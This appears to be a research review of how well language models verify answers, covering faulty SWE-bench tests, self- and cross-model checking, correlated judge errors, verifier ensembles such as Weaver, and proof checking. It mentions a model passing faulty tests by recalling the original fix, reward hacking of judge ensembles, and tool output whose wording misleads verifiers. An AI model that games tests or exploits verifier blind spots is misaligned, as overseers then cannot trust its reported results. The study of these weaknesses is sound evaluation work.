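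The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is nearly as large as the 19% that the best models were failing at the time. METR found valid patches rejected on only one of 27 issues, but its small sample included failures by weaker models. As models improve, they solve most of the sound problems, and faulty tests account for more of the remaining failures. A failure is then no longer strong evidence of a wrong answer, and the test is no longer one-sided.

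Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling release notes that mentioned the parameter the tests required. A model that remembers the original fix can thus pass tests that an equally good independent solution would fail. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its benchmark collection, under the entry *SWE-bench Verified*.

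OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its problems are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. The company Datacurve also audited SWE-bench Pro and, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, found that its tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for Datacurve's own benchmark were 0.3% and 1.1%. An AI model judged which patches were correct, and Datacurve has an interest in the comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that careful test writing greatly reduces both kinds of error.

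Adding tests can lower the resampling ceiling if the new tests reject correct patches. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 62% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the project's own fix. The ceiling depends on the ratio f/t, so a stricter suite raises it only if false passes fall by a larger factor than correct passes. If new tests halve f from 10% to 5% but also reject 60% of correct patches, the ceiling for a generator with a 20% base rate drops from 71% to 67%.

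## Experiments in which models check their own and each other's answers

Most questions people ask language models have no test suite to check the answers. The easiest substitute is to ask a model whether the answer is right. The checker can be the model that wrote the answer, another from the same family, or one from a different company, and how well this works depends heavily on which model checks which.

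### A formal definition of the gap

The generation-verification gap, so far described only in words, has a precise definition in the work of Song and colleagues. A generator f gives answer y to problem x with probability f(y|x), and J(f) is the expected quality of its answers, for instance the share that are correct. A verifier g scores every answer, and a rule w turns each score into a weight of zero or more. Reweighting multiplies the probability of each answer by its weight and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The gap is the gain in expected quality:

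gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f).

Giving accepted answers weight 1 and rejected ones weight 0 has the same effect as resampling until the verifier accepts. On a single problem, the gap is then the resampling ceiling minus the base rate. If a generator is right 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, 67% of accepted answers are correct and the gap is 27 percentage points. The gap is negative if the verifier accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones.

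An accurate generator has little room to improve, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible on that problem. In the example, the gain is about 27 of a possible 60 points, or a little under 45%.

### Where the gap grows and where it vanishes

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had each model judge its own answers. The resulting gain in accuracy is the generation-verification gap. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained no accuracy or lost some, although they could solve some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. This trend appeared only with some prompts, such as those asking the model to reason first and then give a score from 1 to 10, and the absolute gap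 showed no such trend. When one model judged another's answers, a larger verifier widened the gap and a larger generator narrowed it.

On trivia questions, the gap was close to zero at every model size. Qwen2-72B answered 41% of them correctly, but filtering its answers raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that never learned a fact has nothing to compare an answer with.

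Sudoku should be a much better case, because checking a completed grid takes far less work than filling one in. On small 4 × 4 puzzles, filtering raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2% and gained nothing from filtering, because it couldn't reliably carry out even this easy check.

The gap also shrank when the models trained on their own filtered answers. It fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of all sizes. The models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many, so they had probably lost some rare correct answers along with the wrong ones.

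### Self-critique and exact checks on puzzles

Some of the best-known evidence against self-checking comes from GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave the model 100 problems of each of four kinds. It had to combine four numbers to make 24 (Game of 24), colour points so that linked ones differ (graph colouring), plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), and do the same planning task with the names disguised (Mystery Blocksworld). GPT-4 either criticised and revised its own answers over up to 15 rounds or got its verdicts from an exact checker.

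| Task | First answer | Self-critique | Exact checker, says only right or wrong | Exact checker, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-critique hurt most in graph colouring, because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its verdicts, it accepted only 5 of 118 correct colourings (4%) and 7% of wrong ones, so an acceptance was, if anything, slight evidence of an error. In the full system, it kept rejecting good answers until the rounds ran out, which left a later and usually worse answer as the final one. Self-critique helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 accepted 85% of correct plans and 19% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. In the Game of 24, the drop from 5% to 3% was a difference of two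 problems and could easily be chance.

With an exact checker, the content of the criticism made little difference in most tasks. Accuracy on colouring was 34% when the model received a complete list of its errors and 38% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Fresh attempts with no feedback did about as well, so most of the benefit came from guessing repeatedly and keeping a correct guess. In Blocksworld, however, pointing out the first mistake in a plan raised accuracy from 60% to 87%.

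Later models can do some of this checking themselves. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes a method in which the model checks whether each action's preconditions hold at that point in its plan. Using this method, newer models improved their plans without an external checker.

Many newer models also check their work without being asked. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Such phrases don't prove that a real check took place, but they suggest why a separate round of self-checking adds little for the newer models, which may already have fixed the errors they can recognise.

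### Checkers from the same family and from other families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, comparing how models checked their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy.

This measure is close to Song and colleagues' gap, but it pools the answers to all problems, so a verifier can score well by recognising which problems are easy. Suppose a solver is right 90% of the time on one problem and 10% on another, and the verifier accepts every answer to the first and a random tenth of the answers to the second. About 83% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 33 points over the solver's average of 50%. But resampling until the verifier accepts would leave the success rate on each problem unchanged.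 Lu and colleagues tested resampling with 144 pairings, allowing up to ten attempts, and pairings with a higher verifier gain tended to improve more. The measure is therefore useful for ranking pairings, though it may exaggerate the benefit.

Gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked those of other model families. Better solvers accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Similarly, training for reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy as solvers by about 35 points and made them better at checking other families' answers, but reduced their gains from checking their own.

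Model family probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the three arrangements. A strong model checking its own answers has few errors to remove, and those are subtle, whereas many of the solvers it checks from other families are much weaker. The averages don't correct for this difference in solver strength.

Comparing the models' solutions gives more direct evidence. Across 108 pairings of a solver and a verifier from different model families, verifiers passed more wrong answers and produced smaller gains when the two models' solutions were more alike. A second measure of similarity, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, gave the same result. Model strength may also play a part, because two strong models will often write similar solutions just because both are right.

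Gains were also larger for sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions about science, social science or everyday knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Lu and colleagues classed matrix multiplication as a task with no shortcut for checking. Freivalds' check is a shortcut for large matrices, but theirs were only 4 × 4. At that size, testing one random vector takes 48 steps and multiplying outright takes 64, so two tests take more steps than redoing the multiplication.

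### Problem difficulty and the strength of the verifier

A verifier's problem-solving ability predicts its accuracy well only on some problems. Zhou and colleagues, who found that strong generators' errors are harder to catch, also sorted problems by how often 15 models solved them. Verifiers accepted correct answers more reliably on easier problems. On problems of medium difficulty, verification accuracy rose steadily with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, it stopped rising early, at about 65%. This figure averages accuracy on correct answers and accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%.

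On some hard multiple-choice questions, verifiers did worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the verifiers' tendency to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer. If the generator's wrong answers are spread evenly over the two wrong options, the verifier also accepts half of them, because they match its own answer. Its accuracy, averaged over correct and wrong answers, is then 25%. With ten options, such matches are rarer and the effect mostly disappears.

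These patterns affect which pairings of generator and verifier are worth using. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5, because the smaller model's errors were easier to catch. Replacing a small verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o helped most when weak or mid-strength generators worked on problems of medium difficulty. With a strong generator, both verifiers missed most errors, and the upgrade made little difference.

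Most of the models in the study didn't reason at length before giving a verdict. Two that did, from the Qwen3 family, were better at catching errors on easy problems than on hard ones, unlike the other models. They caught fewer errors from strong generators than from weak ones, but the decline was less steep than for the other models.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

If a model's verdicts contain some information about which answers are correct, they can replace an answer key in training. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance is lost by this substitution in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model answered each puzzle several times and judged each answer repeatedly. It then learned to prefer answers it had mostly judged correct over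 those it had mostly judged wrong. For comparison, they trained the same model with the true solutions as labels.

The first stage of training used puzzles with two or three people, and the second used puzzles with four or five. The test included puzzles with up to eight people. Before training, Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, solved 31.0% of the test puzzles.

| Source of the labels | After one stage | After two stages |
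|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdicts | 40.7% | 44.8% |
| True solutions | 46.6% | 53.3% |

The model's own verdicts thus gave well over half of the improvement. Using its own verdicts in the easy first stage and true solutions in the harder second stage also gave 53.3%, so on these puzzles true labels improved the final result only in the second stage, where they made a large difference.

Model size also mattered. The one-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4% at best. The 12-billion-parameter model went from 47.5% to 52.8% when it could also revise its answers after its own feedback, close to the 53.6% it reached with true solutions. That comparison somewhat overstates how well self-training did, because the run with true solutions had only one stage and no revision. A second labelled stage had added almost seven points for the smaller model.

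Self-training mostly made the models better at choosing among answers they could already produce. Their accuracy on a single attempt rose, but their chance of getting at least one correct answer in 32 attempts hardly changed. Self-training also helped much less when the training prompts included proofs and open scientific questions. With those prompts included, Gemma 3 4B gained 1.6 points on a set of competition mathematics problems and 2.9 on word problems with tables, and lost 0.2 on grade-school arithmetic. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model's verdicts are less reliable on open-ended work, but they couldn't test this because they had no answer key for those prompts.

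### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Song and colleagues' results suggested little or no gap for facts, but Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a clear one in *The Future of Facts*. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease.

The models read each fact in ten wordings and then had to either state it or judge whether a proposed version was correct. All the models learned to judge the facts before they could state them. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to state the facts faded much faster than their ability to judge them.

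After the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated only the new version but accepted both when checking answers. The training text contained no statement that the old version was now false. Commercial models showed a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held a given position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

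GPT 5.4 was right half of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, so it was nearly seven times as likely to accept a correct score as a wrong one. Given two conflicting scores, one of them correct, it would accept only the correct one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time, assuming that the two verdicts are independent. Otherwise, it would accept both or neither. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between its ability to state scores and its ability to judge them.

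The two studies probably disagree because they tested different wrong answers. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, so the model already found each wrong answer plausible. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers from outside. A model may well reject somebody else's wrong score and still accept the wrong score it would have given itself. The amount of relevant training text also matters, since the gap in the newer study was small for facts that the text covered either very well or hardly at all.

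### When a verdict should overturn a vote

A common way to use several answers without any verifier is to return the most frequent one. This fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly, but a checker that overrules the vote can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, give a rule for when to trust the checker. Write ρ(v) for the odds that an answer with v votes is correct. A favourable verdict on a challenger with c votes should overturn a majority answer with m votes only if its likelihood ratio Λ satisfies

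Λ > ρ(m) / ρ(c).

Suppose three of four samples give one answer and the fourth gives another. On the development problems, answers with three votes were correct 77.8% of the time and answers with one vote 9.7%, or odds of about 3.5 and 0.11. To justify choosing the single-vote answer, the verdict therefore needs a likelihood ratio above 32.4. The ratio must exceed 9.7 if the leading answer has two votes, and 1 if the answers are tied.

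When small models checked their own answers to these grade-school problems, they approved 57% of the correct ones and 36.5% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.6. Their approval raises the chance that the single-vote answer is correct from about 10% to 15%, far too little to overturn the vote. A separate, larger model approved 86.7% of correct answers and 1.8% of wrong ones, a ratio of 47.5. Its approval raises the same answer's chance to about 84%.

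The rule is stricter than necessary because it ignores the fact that at most one of the competing answers can be correct, which makes evidence for the challenger also evidence against the majority. If the checker is equally likely to approve a wrong challenger whether or not the majority is right, the challenger becomes the more probable answer once Λ exceeds 77.8/9.7, or about 8. Self-checking falls well short of this lower threshold too. On a harder benchmark, the separate checker overturned five three-to-one majorities with a ratio of only 11.8, where the rule required 27.9, and was right every time. It had also found fault with the majority's solution in those cases, which strengthened the evidence.

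### Planted trap answers

To find out why votes go wrong, Agrawal and colleagues had a language model alter existing problems. For each problem, the model identified the method a solver would probably use, then changed one condition so that this method still produced an answer, but a wrong one. In one altered problem, Sara earns $4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first four times, so a solver that counts every mowing gets the wrong answer. Two other models had to solve each altered problem without seeing the original, then apply the old method to confirm that it failed. A second group of alterations changed the answer but left the method valid.

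On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the majority vote was right on 91% of the original problems, 79% of the problems with traps and 94% of the other altered problems. The models could handle unfamiliar problems, but several samples often used the same unsuitable method, and the vote then selected their wrong answer. The traps accounted for 18.5% of the vote's errors on GSM8K but only 5.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

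The main experiment used three small solvers of 4 to 12 billion parameters and drew four answers to each problem. If the answers disagreed, a checker received the competing solutions without their vote counts. For each solution, it had to quote the facts used, mark whether they matched the problem, and list the conditions the method required. An answer could replace the majority answer only if the checker found no fault with it. In a free-form version, the same checker reasoned about the solutions and picked one or none. JEEBench, the third benchmark, contains harder examination problems. The table gives the change from the majority vote in percentage points.

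| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver checks itself, structured | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| Separate checker, structured | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| Separate checker, free-form | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |
| Always picking a correct answer if there is one | +6.1 | +12.4 | +17.9 |

With the same instructions and solutions, changing the checker turned a loss into a gain. The loss on JEEBench could be due to chance, but the other differences from the vote probably are not. The separate checker had helped to approve the altered problems, which could have biased the results in its favour, but the structured method still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points on the original problems.

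Overlooking the changed condition doesn't fully explain why the solvers failed to catch their own errors. In 83% of a sample of 41 checks on trap problems, the solver discussed the condition but still approved a solution that misused it. In Sara's case, the solver quoted the clause about the first four times word for word, then marked payment for every mowing as a match.

Agrawal and colleagues designed the structured format to improve checking, but found that it made checking worse. As the problems got harder, the share of correct answers that the checker approved fell from 87% to 61% and then 25%, so more wrong majorities were left in place. Loosening the rule for combining the checker's findings didn't help, because its own verdicts had become too strict. The format rarely overturned a correct majority, with four such cases in almost 3,000, so it may be useful where a wrong correction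 would do serious harm.

### Strength, independence and shared evidence

The separate checker, gpt-oss-120b, was trained to reason and was about ten times as large as the solvers or larger. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't show whether the checker's independence or its strength made the difference. They also didn't measure how well the checker would have answered the original problems itself. If it would have beaten every method in the table, there would be little practical reason to have it choose among a weaker model's answers. They plan to vary the checker's size within one model family, which would help separate the two explanations.

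*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, uses a regression to estimate whether models are especially likely to accept their own mistakes. It looks only at answers known to be wrong, so every acceptance is a false pass. The regression accounts for how lenient each verifier is in general and how convincing each generator's errors are. A further term, for cases where the verifier and the generator are the same model, measures any extra tendency to accept its own mistakes. Comparing a weak model's self-checks with a strong model's checks of the weak model's work can't isolate that tendency.

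Even a strong checker from another company may depend on the same evidence as the generator. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 each answered more than 90% of Davidson and colleagues' questions about stock-market prices correctly, but they were wrong on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict. Misleading evidence can also come from the software that models use. A search tool might report no errors without making clear that it searched only some of the files.

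*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested verifiers by keeping a false answer fixed and changing only the wording of the tool's output. Verifiers accepted the false answer in all 90 trials where the wording misled about scope, completeness or uncertainty, and in none where the wording was clear. In a further test, verifiers from other companies judged 46 such false answers. Asking them whether the answer was correct, instead of whether the output supported it, didn't reduce false passes on its own. Supplying the missing facts helped somewhat, but the verifiers rejected all 46 only when they were given the facts and asked whether the answer was correct.

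## Experiments on combining several imperfect verifiers

Combining several unreliable checkers can give a more reliable verdict. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right about 98% of the time. But a vote can't correct mistakes that all the judges share. Language models share some of their mistakes, and several recent studies measure how many.

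### The effective number of votes

Record a judge's error on each item as 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if right. The correlation ρ between two judges' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. If n judges' errors all have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the average of their errors has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average over m independent judges would have variance σ²/m, so the panel is worth

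m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At ρ = 0.44, nine judges count as 9/4.52, or about two. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise the number above 1/ρ, about 2.3.

This number doesn't determine how often the majority is right. For example, two panels of nine judges could both have ρ = 0.44, with each judge right 80% of the time. In the first panel, a shared misconception makes all nine judges wrong on 10% of questions, and each judge errs independently on 11% of the rest. In the second, 36% of questions are hard, and each judge errs independently on 56% of those and never on the easy ones.

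| Panel | Majority is right | All nine are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared misconception | 90% | 10% |
| Hard questions | 77% | 0.2% |

On the hard questions, the majority does worse than a single judge, but at least one judge is almost always right. With the shared misconception, no way of choosing among the judges can be right more than 90% of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations aren't enough to determine how often all the models in a pool are wrong together. That rate limits the accuracy of every vote, weighted vote or rule for picking one model's answer. Chen gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and any problem with a mistake in the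 answer key would be among them, but the gap suggests that models fail on some problems for a common reason.

### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On another with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which accounts for part of this agreement. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong.

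On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 points more often, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for these factors. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often than two average models. Picking judges from different companies may therefore protect less against shared mistakes as models improve. Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for others, which overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

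*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ directly, from whether each judge was right or wrong on each item. The judges were nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main task (MNLI), the judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the label chosen most often by 100 people. The average ρ was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses, the average was 0.44, equivalent to 2.0 votes.

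| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, sentence pairs | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI, likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench, better response | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Users need an answer key to identify the best judge, so those without one couldn't replace the panel with that judge. But a unanimous verdict was also much weaker evidence than it seems. On MNLI, 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, while independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.46. Keeping only the best judge from each family didn't help either, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Standard ways of weighting the judges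 closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent prediction, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. One less stable method closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

When a sentence is ambiguous, the most popular human label is not clearly the correct one, and judges that share a different reading of the instructions will seem to make errors together. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

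Judges that work in different ways might fail on different cases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this by comparing three ordinary LLM judges, which reason before giving a verdict, with two decision models, which only return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. All five judged the same 5,003 cases, each a piece of work paired with one grading criterion. For each decision model, they took its 84 most confident errors on graded scales and counted how often the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict. To account for harsh judges, they compared this with how often each LLM judge gave that verdict on other work with the same criterion and human grade.

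The LLM judges repeated 96% of the confident errors made by Jev, one of the decision models, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. They repeated 86.5% of those made by the other, Perplexity's Decider, compared with an expected 48%. Some of these errors are debatable, since most of Jev's came from cases where the human raters disagreed. The overlap still undermines cascades, a common design in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to an expensive one. With the low-priced LLM judges as the second stage, cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same data. Cascades saved money, however, because the LLM judges cost at least 16 times as much as the decision models.

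A model's internal activity might carry a more independent signal than its written verdict. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge fixed claims, and compared their yes-or-no outputs with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activations. If two verifiers have false-pass rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation of their errors on false claims, the share of false claims that both accept is

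p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two verifiers each accept 20% of false claims, 4% of false claims will pass both when their errors are independent, and 8% will when the correlation between their errors is 0.25.

When outputs and probes were set to accept equally many claims, pairs of outputs both accepted 13.3% of false claims, while pairs of probes both accepted 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the term p₁p₂, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The correlation was 0.25 for outputs and 0.28 for probes, so the probes were more accurate but no more independent. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, it was slightly higher across families than within them. When combining two verifiers, then, choosing a more accurate second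 verifier can reduce shared errors more than choosing one from a different family.

### How Weaver learns which verifiers to trust

The best evidence in favour of combining verifiers comes from Weaver, a system first released in 2025. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question and used 33 open models to score them. Some of these were LLM judges and others were reward models, which learn to predict how good an answer is. Weaver selects an answer in four steps:

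1. It rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1 and turns them into accept-or-reject verdicts.
2. It uses a few questions with known answers, about 1% of the total, to estimate the base rate and set the thresholds for acceptance. It also drops verifiers that accept almost everything or almost nothing, if the base rate makes such verdicts uninformative.
3. It estimates how accurate each remaining verifier is from how often pairs of verifiers give the same verdict.
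4. It combines the verdicts by Bayes' rule and picks the answer most likely to be correct.

The third step works without an answer key because accurate verifiers agree more often than they would by chance. If the verifiers' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct, verifiers i and j both accept an answer more often than chance by π(1 − π)dᵢdⱼ. Here π is the share of answers that are correct, and dᵢ is the share of correct answers that verifier i accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts.

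Suppose half of the answers are correct and three verifiers, A, B and C, each accept half of all answers. Any two would both accept 25% of answers by chance, but suppose A and B both accept 37%, A and C 29%, and B and C 28%. Dividing the excesses of 12, 4 and 3 points by π(1 − π), where π is the share of correct answers, gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Each result is the product of two numbers, one per verifier, that measure how much more often the verifier accepts correct answers than wrong ones. The only positive numbers with these products are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. A therefore accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, B 80% and 20%, and C 60% and 40%. Reversing all three signs would fit equally well, so the method must also assume that most verifiers are better than chance. With many verifiers, Weaver looks for the accuracies that best fit all the pairs at once.

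If A accepts an answer that B and C reject, a majority vote rejects it. Bayes' rule multiplies the even starting odds by 9 for A's acceptance, by 1/4 for B's rejection and by 2/3 for C's. This gives odds of 1.5, or a 60% chance that the answer is correct.

Weaver averaged 87.7% over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, while always picking a correct answer when there was one would have scored 91.9%. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, give a lower figure for Weaver on the science questions, 66.4% instead of 72.1%, which reduces the average to 86.2%. Their results on the same data also separate the benefit of weighting from the benefit of having many verifiers:

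| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random answer | 68.4% |
| Most frequent answer | 72.1% |
| Most accurate single verifier, chosen with an answer key | 80.1% |
| Plain average of the verifiers' scores | 83.0% |
| Weaver | 86.2% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

On these figures, Weaver closes about three quarters of the gap between random and perfect selection. A plain average gives most of that gain, and weighting adds about three points. Unlike Kohli's panel, Weaver clearly beats its best single verifier.

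Weaver reached 70.0% when the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B generated the answers and smaller verifiers judged them. Perfect selection would have reached 97.4%, but lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions inflate that figure.

A small number of labels improved Weaver's results. In one test, it averaged 79.0% with a default threshold, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%. Labeling more than 5% brought no further improvement.

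### Errors that no weighting can reveal

Weaver had more to gain from weighting its verifiers than Kohli's panel did. The success rates of Weaver's larger verifiers spanned about 29 points, so giving the worse ones less weight could help a lot. The error rates of Kohli's judges on MNLI all lay between 28% and 36%, so no judge deserved much more weight than the others. Weaver also only has to rank answers to the same question. If every verifier overrates all the answers to a question equally, their ranking doesn't change.

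Weighting fails when all the verifiers overrate the same wrong answer. Suppose A, B and C accept all the long answers and no others, and length has nothing to do with correctness. Any two of them both accept 50% of answers, 25 percentage points more than they would by chance, so the third step yields perfect accuracy for all three. The calculation needs errors to be independent because it treats all agreement beyond chance as evidence of accuracy. Lee and colleagues consider full independence unlikely in practice. An older method that relies on it did worse than a plain average in 7 of their 10 comparisons.

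Lee and colleagues' own method, FUSE, uses no labels. It adjusts the thresholds until groups of three verifiers behave as if their errors were nearly independent, and it roughly matched Weaver on the 70B data. It did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with 50 answers per question from Gemini 3 Pro. A random answer was right 52.1% of the time, Weaver's choice 51.2% and FUSE's 54.3%. Perfect selection would have scored 100%, because Lee and colleagues had removed questions with no correct answer among the 50. The best of the seven verifiers scored only 53.5% on its own, so any weighting had little information to use.

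Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives one essay 8 points and another 6, the first essay may be better by two points, or the essays may be equally good and every judge may overrate the first by two. The scores, any weighted average of them, and any measure of disagreement are the same in both cases. Searching through more answers makes the problem worse, but under their assumptions, the bound on the loss of quality grows slowly. It increases by a factor of about 1.7 when the number of answers rises from 10 to 1,000.

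Checking for contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. If both accept only the false claim, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset.

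Finding the rest takes information from outside the panel, such as known answers or an exact check. A single stronger judge is a poor substitute because random errors in the reference look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel, as Afrin and Shihab show. Two references can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a judge from outside the panel.

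## Experiments on finding errors in long mathematical proofs

Mathematicians write most proofs in a mixture of prose and formulas that no exact checker can read. A program such as Lean can check a proof once somebody has translated it into a formal language, but Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that translating research mathematics can take experts months or years. Until a proof has been translated, a person or a language model has to read it as written, usually with no reference solution to compare it with.

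One wrong step can invalidate a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three of them a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two depended on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count another 14 proofs that needed repairs within days, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics.

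*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that a wrong step also tends to look like the steps around it, because the rest of the proof can follow validly from it. Longer proofs are more likely to contain such a step. If each step of a 100-step proof independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being correct. False alarms add up in the same way, so a verifier that wrongly flags 1% of correct steps will reject a flawless 100-step proof 63% of the time.

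### Weak verifiers accept almost every step

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, measured how well models find wrong steps in competition mathematics. They took 80 recent problems, from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, and had three leading models of the time write solutions. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. They marked 42% of the steps wrong, counting any step that contained a mistake, lacked a needed justification, or relied on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

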